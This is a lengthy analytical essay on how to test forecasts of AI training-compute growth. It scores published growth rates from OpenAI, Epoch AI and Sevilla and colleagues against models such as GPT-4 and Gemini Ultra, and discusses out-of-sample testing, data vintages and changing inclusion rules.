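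In its 2024 update, Epoch AI dropped the two groups and ranked models by compute instead. The slowdown it found around 2018 is closer to the single-trend explanation, at least for the largest models. It also concluded that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from the same company, "single-handedly warp the trend" at the frontier, so both of the 2022 explanations may have been attempts to account for those two programs.

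### How much depends on the Go programs

The stall that Lyzhov found depends on the same two programs. Epoch AI once described them as using over ten times the compute of any earlier model, but its current table gives both much lower figures, and neither set a record. In that table, Google's 2016 translation system held the record at the end of 2017, at 6.6e21 FLOP.

With these figures, the largest run grew 22-fold from the start of 2015 to the start of 2018, or about 4.5 doublings, and 47-fold from then until the spring of 2021, or about 5.5 doublings. So the record kept growing after 2018, but these figures no longer show ten doublings before then. The forecast still fails, because the 3.4-month trend required more than ten doublings in each period. Whether it failed because growth slowed or because the largest runs had never grown that fast depends largely on how one counts the computation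 that the Go programs used for simulated games.

### What a reader could have noticed in 2018

Readers in 2018 could not have known that the record for training compute would barely rise over the next two years, but OpenAI's post contained several reasons to expect a large error in forecasts based on its trend.

Most importantly, the slope depended heavily on a few late systems. OpenAI published its estimates for 11 of the 15 systems, and Carey gives the figure for AlphaGo Zero. A line fitted to these 12 values has a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's published figure. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero, which used over 20 times as much compute as the next largest of the 12, lengthens the doubling time only to 3.7 months. Leaving out the three high-compute Google systems from autumn 2016 as well lengthens it to 5.7 months, based on the eight remaining systems from 2012 to 2015. This matches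 the later estimate for 2012–2022 partly by luck, since eight scattered points determine a slope poorly. Still, including the four later systems, all released within about a year, raises the growth rate from 4.3x to 12.4x per year.

OpenAI also visibly favoured compute-heavy results, putting recent work that had used modest amounts of compute in an appendix outside the analysis. This is a reasonable way to study the largest runs, but every new point then depends on an organisation paying for another large run, and very few were doing so at the end of 2017.

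OpenAI's account of the growth was another reason for caution. Most results used 1 to 8 graphics chips in 2012–2014 and 10 to 100 in 2014–2016. After that, new training methods and specialised chips let researchers use many more at once. The smooth line summarised a few separate jumps in the number of chips that one training run could use, all within five and a half years. Brockman's forecast could hold only if such jumps continued for almost as long again.

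Finally, the post gave no interval for its doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues later calculated one of 2.8 to 6.2 months for the same period, which implies five-year growth of between about 800-fold and nearly 3 million-fold. Even 800-fold growth from AlphaGo Zero would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute.

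## What makes a test of a compute trend out-of-sample

An out-of-sample test compares a fitted trend with data that played no part in fitting or choosing it. Lyzhov's check of OpenAI's 2018 trend qualifies, because every model Lyzhov added came out after OpenAI's post. But OpenAI had not specified a starting point, a target date or a margin of error, so readers could still disagree about how far the trend was off. In a planned test, researchers set all three before the results are in.

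### The steps of a test

A complete test of a compute trend takes six steps:

1. The forecaster saves a dated copy of the dataset and writes down the inclusion rule, the curve, the observed window and the forecast origin.
2. The forecaster publishes a forecast of a specific quantity on a specific date, with a prediction interval.
3. Everyone waits, and nobody changes the choices made in step 1.
4. On the target date, someone measures the outcome by the same rules and calculates the error in orders of magnitude: error = log10(forecast) − log10(outcome).
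5. After several such forecasts, someone counts the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. This share is called the coverage, and for 90% intervals it should be near 90%.
6. The same person scores some simple rival forecasts in the same way.

Saving the dataset matters because the list of notable models keeps changing, even for past years. A model can qualify by collecting 1,000 citations, which can take years, so a list of pre-2020 models drawn up in 2024 includes some that did not yet qualify in 2020. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this kind of problem data leakage, meaning that the forecast uses information from after the forecast date.

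Measuring errors in orders of magnitude (OOM) treats overshoots and undershoots by the same factor as equally large. A forecast of twice the outcome has an error of +0.30 OOM, and a forecast of half the outcome has an error of −0.30 OOM. As percentages, these errors would be +100% and −50%.

Measuring coverage takes many outcomes. Suppose a forecaster publishes ten 90% intervals that are too narrow, so that each has only a 70% chance of containing its outcome. If the outcomes are independent, there is still a 38% chance that eight or more of the intervals contain their outcomes, and coverage would look acceptable.

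The test includes rival forecasts because a small error means little if a cruder method does as well. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observed value, as the minimum standard. It is very hard to beat for some series, such as stock prices, but easy to beat for training compute, where beating it shows only that compute grew. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years (about 1.4x growth per year), is somewhat harder to beat. The most useful rival is the previous published growth rate, since a new analysis ought to improve on the one it replaces.

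### Forecasts in advance, simulated forecasts and retrodictions

Few compute forecasts have gone through all six steps. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) completed the first two by publishing 90% intervals for the number of models that will exceed regulatory compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Nobody can fully score the intervals before then.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also made its forecast in advance, but its intervals are harder to score. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6x per year and 235 notable models exceed 1e26 FLOP by 2030. The 80% intervals around that scenario cover uncertainty about hardware, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models, but not about investment. For investment, Epoch adds a conservative scenario with 61 models and an aggressive one with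 528, but gives neither a probability. If the 2030 count falls outside the median scenario's interval but between those two extremes, it will be impossible to say whether the forecast failed.

A retrodiction forecasts events that were already known when it was made. In its strict form, the simulated past forecast, the analyst hides all data after a cut-off date, fits the trend to the earlier data and predicts the hidden part. Farmer and Lafond call this method hindcasting in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), where they apply it to the costs of 53 technologies. They chose it because it resists overfitting, mimics what a real forecaster does and makes efficient use of limited data. They consider it particularly important when the model is mis-specified, as they expect any simple model of technological progress to be. Trends in compute have the same problem, since constant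 growth is at best an approximation.

Epoch tested its model-count forecasts in this way. Its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across the four highest thresholds it checked when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. Epoch took these results as some assurance that its 2030 forecasts are roughly right, but the evidence is limited. Both tests cover only 2024, and Epoch reports no rival forecast for comparison. An error of five models could be large at the highest thresholds, because in a typical year only about three models come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The tests also used a simplified forecasting model that extended the compute trend directly, while the 2030 forecasts build the trend up from investment, hardware prices and training time.

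In the weakest form of retrodiction, the analyst withholds no data from the fit. Epoch's 2024 check of its 4–5x growth rate is an example. The two models it was checked against, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, can hardly have changed a slope fitted to 333 notable models. Hindsight probably had more influence on the choice of 4–5x as the summary. The 2024 update contains growth rates from 3.7x to 9.5x per year for different groups and definitions, and Epoch already knew how large the two models were when it settled on 4–5x.

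### Why cross-validation is mostly a test of interpolation

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that cross-validation turns forecasting into filling in missing values if the analyst draws the groups, or folds, at random. This is easy to mistake for a test of forecasting because it also scores predictions of held-out data.

Epoch AI describes its 2024 procedure only as 10-fold cross-validation, without explaining how it drew the folds. However it did so, at most one of the ten scores measures a forecast. If Epoch drew the folds at random, none does. If it cut the series into ten consecutive blocks, only the score for the last block does, because only that block comes after all the data used to predict it.

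Cross-validation with random folds works for models that predict each value from the few values just before it, provided that the remaining errors are uncorrelated. When errors are correlated over time, it underestimates the forecast error. A single straight line through the frontier models has correlated errors because growth slowed around 2018, which makes the line miss in the same direction for years at a time.

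*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared methods of estimating forecast error on 62 real-world series and three synthetic ones. Cross-validation could be used for series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. For real-world series whose behaviour changes, tests that kept the data in time order gave the most accurate estimates.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has since applied such a test to AI capabilities rather than compute. It fits each curve to the earliest data points, scores it on later ones, then adds one observation to the fitting window and repeats the process. Epoch chose its main horizon, six months, beforehand, but its choice of curves still relied on hindsight. The curve that performed best on three of the four measures has separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and an analyst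 working in early 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, would have had no reason to propose it.

### Scoring published growth rates on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch's retrodiction from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, late May 2020) also works with growth rates that did not depend on its two targets, GPT-4 (2e25, March 2023) and Gemini Ultra (5e25, December 2023). The horizons are 2.79 and 3.53 years, so at 4.4x per year the forecast for GPT-4 is:

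3e23 × 4.4^2.79 ≈ 1.9e25 FLOP

The error is log10(1.9e25 / 2e25), or about −0.03 OOM.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Forecast for GPT-4 | Error (OOM) | Forecast for Gemini Ultra | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | No growth | 3.0e23 | −1.82 | 3.0e23 | −2.22 |
| 1.4x | Moore's law | 7.9e23 | −1.40 | 1.0e24 | −1.69 |
| 2.3x | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 3.1e24 | −0.81 | 5.7e24 | −0.95 |
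| 3.2x | Epoch, notable models to June 2020 | 7.7e24 | −0.41 | 1.8e25 | −0.44 |
| 4.4x | Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1.9e25 | −0.03 | 5.6e25 | +0.05 |
| 6.9x | Epoch, frontier models (top 10) to June 2020 | 6.6e25 | +0.52 | 2.7e26 | +0.74 |
| 11.5x | OpenAI, 2018 | 2.8e26 | +1.14 | 1.6e27 | +1.52 |

OpenAI's rate overestimates GPT-4's training compute about 14-fold and Gemini Ultra's about 33-fold. For GPT-4, it does only slightly better than Moore's law, which underestimates the compute 25-fold. The two rates based on data before June 2020 are off by factors of about 3 to 5.

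Extrapolating the growth rate for all models in the paper by Sevilla and colleagues gives almost exactly the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The paper's rate for large-scale models gives forecasts that are too low by a factor of about 6 for GPT-4 and 9 for Gemini Ultra. In 2022, someone forecasting the largest model would have had good reason to choose that large-scale rate. The paper's rate for record-setters, equivalent to 3.0x per year without the two Go programs, gives forecasts that are too low by a factor of about 3 for both models. So only the all-models rate predicted GPT-4 well, and it was measured mostly on much smaller models.

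Extrapolating from the growth rates' confidence intervals gives a similar result. The interval for all models, 3.8x to 5.3x per year, implies 1.3e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.3e25 to 1.1e26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, and both outcomes fall within these ranges. The interval for large-scale models ends at 3.0x per year, and both outcomes are more than three times the compute implied by that rate. With the pre-June-2020 data, both outcomes fall above the range for notable models and below the range for frontier models. Proper prediction intervals would have been wider and might have contained more of the outcomes.

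Several features of the exercise weaken even the successful result:

- The 2022 paper's data ran to February 2022, so about 21 of the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 were inside its observed window. The part that was really out of sample lasted 13 months for GPT-4 and 22 for Gemini Ultra.
- The two targets came out nine months apart and share an origin. If growth from 2020 to early 2023 happened to suit one rate, that rate gets credit twice.
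- Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is only a speculative estimate, so the test can't measure an error as small as 0.03 OOM.

The choice of target dates matters too, because the record for training compute rises in jumps and both targets fall just after one. On the day before GPT-4's release, the largest models in Epoch's table had used about as much compute as PaLM, 2.5e24 FLOP. For that day, the 4.4x forecast was about seven times too high and the 2.3x forecast was nearly right. GPT-4's release reversed which forecast was more accurate. A test should therefore specify whether it scores forecasts against the record on a fixed date or against the training compute of the next model to break the record.

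### How the origin changes the score

The forecast origin can matter as much as the growth rate. Suppose that the record really follows a path that starts at L0 and grows by a factor g* each year. A forecast from C0 at growth factor g then has the error:

error = log10(C0 / L0) + h × log10(g / g*)

An origin ten times above the path adds one order of magnitude to the error at every horizon. The error from a wrong growth rate starts at zero and grows each year, so over short horizons the choice of origin can hide it completely.

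AlphaGo Zero shows how large the effect can be. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 2e23 FLOP. Growth of 4.4x per year from that figure in October 2017 would give about 30 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch's current estimate for AlphaGo Zero is much lower, and the same calculation from it gives about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. However, a forecaster using Epoch's table would have started from Google's translation system, which held the record for training compute at the time.

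| Origin | Years to GPT-4 | At 2.3x per year | At 4.4x per year | At 11.5x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero at 2e23 FLOP, October 2017 | 5.4 | 1.1 times too low | 30 times too high | 5,300 times too high |
| Record in Epoch's current table, October 2017 (6.6e21) | 5.4 | 34 times too low | about right | 180 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (3e23) | 2.8 | 6.5 times too low | 1.1 times too low | 14 times too high |
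| PaLM, April 2022 (2.5e24) | 0.9 | 3.7 times too low | 2.0 times too low | 1.2 times too high |

Each of the three growth rates gives the most accurate forecast from at least one starting point. OpenAI's rate is the least accurate of the three from GPT-3 but the most accurate from PaLM, because GPT-4 came less than a year after PaLM and used eight times as much compute. An analyst who chose the starting point after seeing the results could therefore defend any of the three rates.

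Tashman (2000), in a review of out-of-sample tests, recommends rolling origins for this reason among others. In a fixed-origin test, all forecasts start from one date. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster makes a forecast, moves the origin forward, refits the trend with the new data and forecasts again. A single origin gives only one error for each horizon, and that error may reflect something peculiar to the period. Many origins give a distribution of errors. For compute, a forecaster could start from the largest known model on 1 January of every year and report all the results, including the poor ones.

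Overlapping forecasts in a rolling-origin test have related errors, however, because they are tested on some of the same outcomes. Two-year forecasts from January 2021 and January 2022, for example, both cover 2022. The earliest origins also leave very little data to fit. Fitting the trend to all models from 2010 up to each origin uses the most data, while dropping the oldest models at each new origin lets the estimate adapt after a structural break.

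Analysts have similar freedom in choosing the date that splits the data into a fitting part and a test part. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found that choosing the split after trying several can more than triple the rate at which standard tests wrongly find a difference in accuracy, for example from an intended 5% to more than 15%.

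### The case against out-of-sample tests

Some econometricians think out-of-sample tests are overrated. Researchers often conclude that a predictive relationship found in the full dataset is spurious if it fails on held-out data, but Inoue and Kilian (2005) dispute this in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. Splitting a dataset leaves less information for each part of the analysis, which lowers the test's power (its chance of detecting a relationship that exists). With correct significance thresholds, in-sample tests are equally reliable when there is no relationship, and in many practical cases they are better at detecting one.

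Diebold helped invent a test for comparing forecasts. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012), he makes the related complaint that much of the later literature uses it to compare models by simulating past forecasts. He considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling for that task. BIC is a full-sample method, and for the frontier models it detected the 2018 slowdown much more clearly than cross-validation did.

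These arguments are strong when the question is whether a stable relationship exists. In the 2002 version of their paper, Inoue and Kilian assume that the statistical properties of the predictors do not change over time. A compute forecaster can't likewise assume that growth will stay the same, because that is what is in doubt. Full-sample methods are therefore the better way to establish what happened between 2010 and 2024, but they can't replace testing the trend on models released afterwards.

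An out-of-sample test can still have too little power to detect a change in the trend. When Epoch looked only at notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it found growth of 4.4x per year, the same as the 2022 estimate, and concluded that the trend seemed to have held. But the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, which included both the 2.3x rate for large-scale models and OpenAI's 11.5x, so growth could have changed a great deal without this test detecting it.

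Inoue and Kilian also point out that out-of-sample results are as easy to mine as in-sample ones. Once researchers have run the test, they know how each model performed on the held-out data, and they can try others before publishing. The same effect can arise without anyone intending it, if several researchers try different models and only the successful ones are published. In this section's tables, the five published growth rates and four origins give 20 combinations for GPT-4 alone, and a few were bound to come close. Only a forecast published before the outcome rules this out, and even then readers need to see the forecasts that failed.

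### Criteria for calling a trend validated

A claim that a trend has been "validated" should state the series, horizon and tolerance. The horizon has to be long enough for the tolerance, or contradictory trends can both pass. A factor of 3 in either direction is a reasonable tolerance for the largest model, because Epoch gives even its confident estimates that margin. With that tolerance, forecasts of 2.3x and 4.4x growth per year can both pass until they differ by more than a factor of nine, which takes 3.4 years. Separating 4.4x from 11.5x takes 2.3 years.

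The table grades the evidence on that basis. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a forecaster who fixed different ones in advance could defend them.

| What one may say | Evidence required | Example for the largest model by training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The trend describes the past | A fit to a named series and window, with or without random cross-validation | Growth rate for 2010–2024, with no claim about later years |
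| The trend survived a simulated forecast | Data, definitions and rates available at the cut-off; several origins chosen by rule; smaller errors than Moore's law and the previous published rate | Record on 1 January of each year, two years ahead, with a median error within a factor of 3 |
| The trend passed one advance test | Rate, origin and interval published before the outcome; the outcome measured by the same rules | Record on one stated date, at least 3.5 years ahead, within a factor of 3 and inside the interval |
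| The trend is validated up to a stated horizon | At least ten advance forecasts from different origins, most of them covering separate periods; all results reported; smaller errors than the same rivals | Record 3.5 years ahead, with at least eight in ten forecasts within a factor of 3 and 90% intervals that contain about nine in ten outcomes |

Reaching the highest grade for one series at that horizon would take 35 years, because it requires ten non-overlapping periods of 3.5 years. Forecasters could collect evidence faster over one-year horizons, but a one-year test can't distinguish between 2.3x and 4.4x at this tolerance. They could also pool forecasts for separate companies, but the errors would not be independent because the companies compete with each other.

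Each series also needs its own test, because good forecasts of typical notable models would not show that the same rate holds for the largest model. If a paper publishes several rates, each should be scored. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, one of the 2022 paper's rates gave forecasts within a factor of 1.2, another gave forecasts about 3 times too low, and a third gave forecasts 6 to 9 times too low.

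## What a larger dataset can and cannot test

In 2024, Epoch AI refitted its trend to 333 compute estimates for models since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 fit. The new growth rate was 4.1x per year, close to the earlier 4.4x. But the two fits cover mostly the same years, so much of this agreement would have appeared whatever happened after 2022.

Four kinds of change can separate one version of a dataset from the next:

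- Models released after the old cut-off test the forecast, because nobody could have used them to make it.
- Older models that researchers add later test whether the first sample was representative.
- Revised estimates for models already on the list test the measurement.
- New inclusion rules test nothing, because they change the question that the trend answers.

Epoch AI made all four between 2022 and 2024. In 2023, it reported adding or editing data for over 400 systems, and adding 170 compute estimates within six months. The 2022 fit used fewer than 170 estimates in total, so many of the new ones were presumably for older models.

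### What the new releases show

Epoch AI's 90% interval for models released between February 2022 and May 2024 alone is 1.5x to 11.8x per year. This range includes the 2.3x of large-scale models, the 9.5x that Epoch found for notable language models since 2017, and OpenAI's 11.5x. It excludes a complete stall and, narrowly, growth at the pace of Moore's law (1.4x), while the pre-2010 trend of about 1.5x is on the boundary. Over those 27 months, compute would grow 6.5-fold at 2.3x per year and 240-fold at 11.5x per year.

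Epoch did not report how many of the 333 models were new releases, but the width of the interval gives a rough idea:

standard error of the slope = scatter / (√n × spread of release dates)

On a logarithmic scale, the interval is 0.90 orders of magnitude (OOM) wide, which implies a standard error of 0.27 OOM per year. The scatter around Epoch's trend line is about 1.8 OOM, and dates spread evenly over 27 months have a standard deviation of 0.65 years. Together, these figures imply a sample of about 100 models. If this is right, more than half of the 235 additional estimates were for older models and did not test the forecast.

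### Why a stall barely changes a pooled refit

The pooled interval, 3.7x to 4.6x, is much narrower than the one for new releases, but most of its precision comes from models that were already out when Sevilla and colleagues made their fit. A small example shows how little the last two years of data can affect the pooled estimate.

Suppose that log10(compute) rises by 0.6 per year for 12 years, from 0 to 7.2, and then stays at 7.2 for two years. There are 15 annual values, from year 0 to year 14, and the average year is 7. The last two values fall 0.6 and 1.2 below the old line, so refitting changes the slope by:

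(6 × −0.6 + 7 × −1.2) / 280 ≈ −0.043

The divisor, 280, is the sum of the squared distances of all 15 years from year 7. The slope falls from 0.60 to 0.557 OOM per year, so annual growth falls from 4.0x to 3.6x. The refitted line still fits closely, with an R² of 0.99. An analyst who saw only the two growth rates would think the trend had nearly held, although growth had stopped. The original line, extended without refitting, overshoots the last value 16-fold.

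Real datasets contain more recent models than old ones, so recent years get more weight in the fit. With 100 models in the two flat years and 18 in each of the 13 earlier ones, the slope falls to 0.533, or 3.4x a year. If growth had been 4.4x a year before the stall, the refit would give 3.7x, which is the lower end of Epoch's pooled interval. The narrow pooled interval could therefore only just have ruled out a stall, whereas the wide interval for new releases excluded one more clearly.

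Later refits have stayed in the same range. Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x per year in a fit to models since 2010. Our World in Data, a website that republishes research data, fits its own line to Epoch's notable models. That line grows 4.3x per year from 2010 to August 2026, according to the website's *data-diff* (2026), an automated comparison of two copies of the data. The estimates are steady partly because each refit reuses nearly all the data behind the one before.

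### Scoring new releases against the frozen line

A better test is to extend the 2022 line unchanged and measure how far above or below it the new releases fall on average. With about 100 new releases and a scatter of 1.8 OOM, chance alone would move that average by up to 0.30 OOM (a factor of two) in either direction nine times out of ten. The table shows the average gap that different growth rates would have produced by May 2024.

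| Actual growth per year after February 2022 | Inside Epoch's interval for new releases? | Average position relative to the frozen 4.4x line |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (complete stall) | No | 5.3 times too low |
| 1.4x (Moore's law) | No, narrowly | 3.6 times too low |
| 2.3x (large-scale models, 2022 paper) | Yes | 2.1 times too low |
| 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | Yes | 1.4 times too low |
| 9.5x (notable language models) | Yes | 2.4 times too high |
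| 11.5x (OpenAI, 2018) | Yes, narrowly | 2.9 times too high |

By this measure, the same 100 models could have ruled out 9.5x and 11.5x and, narrowly, 2.3x. Refitting the slope to the new releases alone ignores their level, which is more informative than the slope over a short period. These figures treat the frozen line as exact, and allowing for its error would leave 2.3x undecided.

### How adding older models lowered the line

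The frozen-line test works only if the new releases come from the same kind of sample as the old ones, and Epoch's sample has changed a great deal.

Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a larger dataset would contain more of the less-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that use less compute. If researchers added such papers evenly across the years, the trend line would move down without changing its slope.

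The later data show that the first sample, from 2022, was badly unrepresentative in its level, though its slope was apparently quite good. Our World in Data's line starts at 1.7e14 FLOP in January 2010 and reaches 5.6e24 FLOP at the end of August 2026. The 2022 line started at about 1e15 FLOP, so the newer line begins at about a sixth of that level. By February 2022, the newer line is at 7.6e21 FLOP, about an eighth of the 2022 line's 6e22.

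Scoring the 2022 line directly against the 2026 list of notable models would therefore be misleading. The 2022 line, extended at its own rate, is at 5e25 FLOP in August 2026, nine times as high as the newer line, but nearly all of that gap already existed in February 2022. A reasonable correction is to use the pre-2022 models in the new dataset to measure how far the newer line sits from the 2022 line, shift the 2022 line by that amount without changing its slope, and then score it against the new releases. This assumes that the sample changed in the same way before and after the cut-off.

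The agreement in slope may also be partly lucky. Epoch AI's 2024 data gave 3.2x per year for notable models up to June 2020 (interval 2.7x to 3.8x), but Sevilla and colleagues found 4.4x for a window that ended 20 months later. As the stall example suggests, compute would have to grow extremely fast, or jump suddenly, in the last 20 months of a 12-year window to raise the slope that much. More likely, the models added to the dataset after 2022 flattened the line for the 2010s, and higher values after 2020 brought the pooled rate back up to 4.1x. The pooled rate would then be close to 4.4x because these two changes nearly cancelled.

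Revised estimates matter less for the pooled trend than for a small group of very large models. Cutting the estimate for one model in 98 by a factor of 200, as large as the gap between the two figures for AlphaGo Zero, lowers the average level by only about 5%. In a group of seven or ten models, the same cut can determine the result. Testing the measurement properly would require matching models by name across two versions of the dataset and checking whether the revisions grow or shrink with release date, since only that pattern would change the trend's slope.

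### A new definition of the frontier

Epoch's 2024 update also switched from the old rule for large-scale models, which compared each model with the average for its time, to the top-ten rule for frontier models. On the same data, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.7x per year under the old rule (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x) and 5.3x under the new one (4.9x to 5.7x). The intervals don't overlap, and over six years the higher rate produces 8.6 times as much growth.

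The main estimate of frontier growth rose from 2.3x in the 2022 paper to 5.3x in the 2024 update. On a logarithmic scale, the new rule accounts for a little over two-fifths of that increase. The rest, from 2.3x to 3.7x, reflects new releases, added older models, revised estimates and a different window, since the 2022 figure covered only 2016 to 2022. Testing the 2.3x forecast would have required a growth rate under the old rule for large-scale models released after February 2022, which Epoch did not publish.

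Epoch switched to the top-ten rule because it is less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and because it picks out models that seem more like frontier models. Another advantage is that adding small models to the database can't change the top ten. Under the old rule, adding them lowers the average, so a medium-sized model from years ago can become large-scale without anyone revising its compute estimate.

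However, the top-ten rule depends on how complete the early data are. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, its current rulebook, describes coverage of 2010–2018 as fair but less thorough than later coverage. It lists 131 language models and 152 vision models for that period, against 1,801 and 536 since 2018. When a list is incomplete, its ten largest models include some that would not make the top ten of a full list. That lowers the early part of the frontier series and makes the slope steeper. It is unclear how much of the 5.3x comes from this, but treating the new figure as simply a more accurate version of the old one would be a mistake.

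The main question has since changed again and now concerns only frontier language models. Epoch AI now features a growth rate of 5x per year for these models (90% interval 4x to 6x). This is close to the earlier 4–5x, but it does not confirm that forecast, which covered all kinds of models.

### How models get onto the list

Because citations take years to build up, Sevilla and colleagues used what they called a subjective selection for models released from 2020 onwards. Judgement therefore plays a large part in choosing the models that could test their forecast.

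It is hard to say whether selecting models by judgement makes estimated growth too fast or too slow. Sevilla and colleagues thought that judgement favours large, recent models, and that including more of them lengthens the doubling time, because training compute had grown more slowly among the largest models in their data than among the others. But if recent models are included partly because they are large, while older ones are included for their citations regardless of size, the fitted line will be too steep.

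The formal criteria have also changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, required more than 1,000 citations for a model to count as highly cited. The current rulebook requires more than 5,000, although Epoch's main database page still gave 1,000 in July 2026. The rulebook also admits any model that cost more than $1 million to train, or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. This makes it harder to miss expensive models that few people cite. But training cost rises with compute, so the rule selects models by almost the same quantity the trend measures. It probably steepens the pooled trend, because many recent models can qualify this way but few from the early 2010s could have.

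Small models are the most likely to be missing. Epoch AI has said that at thresholds well below the frontier, such as 1e23 FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which count only notable models with compute estimates. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months, so the newest part of the series has too many large models at first, and its average compute falls as smaller ones are added. A test of the trend for notable models should therefore leave out at least the last few months. This does not help with models that companies keep secret, which are more likely to be large.

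Our World in Data's comparison of the copies from 19 and 30 August 2026 shows that the list can change even within 11 days. The later copy has three new models and lacks one that was released on 13 August. One of the additions, LongCat-2.0, had come out two months earlier and was the only one of the three with a compute estimate.

### What economists do about revised data

Economists have the same problem with figures such as GDP, which statistical agencies revise for years. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, call the data available on a given date a vintage. They spent eight years searching through old publications to reconstruct the data a forecaster would have seen in the middle of every quarter since November 1965.

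Some of the revisions they found are as large as anything in the compute data. In the 1995 vintage, US business investment grew 5.7% per year in the first half of the 1990s. In the 1999 vintage, the figure for the same years was 2.7%, largely because the government had changed how it adjusted for prices, which is mostly a change of rules in the terms used above. A forecast of 5.7% would have matched the 1995 data but been far too high when checked against the 1999 data.

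Croushore and Stark then tested whether vintages matter for judging forecasts. They used a simple model to forecast output growth over the following year, repeatedly from 1965 onwards, once with the data available at each date and once with the 1999 data. The typical errors were almost identical, at 2.38 and 2.40 percentage points, though the two sets of forecasts differed noticeably in some periods. The choice of outcome data mattered more. When they scored the forecasts against the figures published just before the next major revision, the errors rose to 2.80 and 2.85.

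This result supports keeping vintages less strongly than one might expect, and Croushore and Stark warned that it might not extend to other models. But their later paper, *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2002), showed that forecast errors can look deceptively small when analysts use the latest data instead of the data available at the time.

For compute, the choice of outcome data is probably the more important lesson. Croushore and Stark point out that one could reasonably excuse a forecaster from predicting changes in the government's methods. Similarly, nobody in 2022 should have been expected to predict that Epoch would add hundreds of smaller models or redefine the frontier. A fair test scores the forecast under the rules that applied when it was made and reports any results under newer rules separately.

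### Which old versions of Epoch's data survive

The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now lets anyone download every past version of its series. Epoch offers no equivalent. According to *Data on AI Models* (2025), Epoch AI updates its public data file daily at a single address, so each new version replaces the last. The early-2024 guide describes an automatic monthly backup to Epoch's own Google Drive. If Epoch still has those files, publishing them would solve most of the problem.

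By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three entries, all about documentation and presentation. It lists no additions, removals or revised estimates for individual models, and does not mention the higher citation threshold.

The code is easier to obtain than the original data. Epoch linked the code for its 2024 analysis, and Sevilla and colleagues have a public repository for theirs. But that repository has no tagged releases, and its data link leads to Epoch's database instead of a saved copy of the 2022 list. A researcher can rerun the method but would need to get the original 98 estimates elsewhere to reproduce the frozen fit exactly.

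Two other sources make a reasonably clean test possible. One is Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), the spreadsheet that Epoch used before moving its database in January 2024. It is still public, labelled as an old copy. The other is Our World in Data's archive, which keeps dated copies of its charts. These include *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), from September 2025, and *Notable AI models* (2025), archived on 27 November 2026 with data retrieved the day before. The November copy also separates figures that developers reported from those that Epoch estimated.

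An analyst could fit the trend to the notable models in the spreadsheet and score it on models in the November archive released from February 2024 to the middle of 2026. The analyst could also compare models that appear in both versions to see how far Epoch had revised its estimates, and check which older models appear only in the archive to see how the sample had changed. The forecast would still be simulated, since Epoch has already published growth rates covering those years.

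## Deciding what was forecast and whether it can still be measured

A forecast can be scored against archived data only if it had a specified target that can still be measured. Epoch AI did not specify one for its May 2024 growth rate of 4–5x per year, which it drew from fits to notable models, to the ten largest models and to the top models of individual companies. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the choice of target hardly mattered because GPT-4 was the largest known model, the best-performing one and OpenAI's flagship, but by 2025 those were three different models.

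### Three targets that separated after GPT-4

Epoch AI judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. It also found that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing 5x per year.

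| Target | Change since GPT-4 | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run by anyone | 25-fold by July 2025 (Grok 4) | 4.0x |
| Best-performing models | Mostly less than 3-fold by September 2025 | Less than 1.6x |
| OpenAI's flagship | Up to GPT-4.5, then down to GPT-5 | No steady rate |

A forecast of 4–5x growth a year was about right for the largest training run but badly wrong for the best-performing models. It implied that those models would use 32 to 56 times GPT-4's compute by September 2025.

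Deciding whether the second target has been met also takes judgement, because models rank differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's example of a large model that did not clearly beat its rivals was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it described as having more than three times GPT-4's training compute. But a list Epoch compiled in mid-2025 gives Behemoth a preliminary figure of 5.2e25 FLOP, or 2.5 times GPT-4's.

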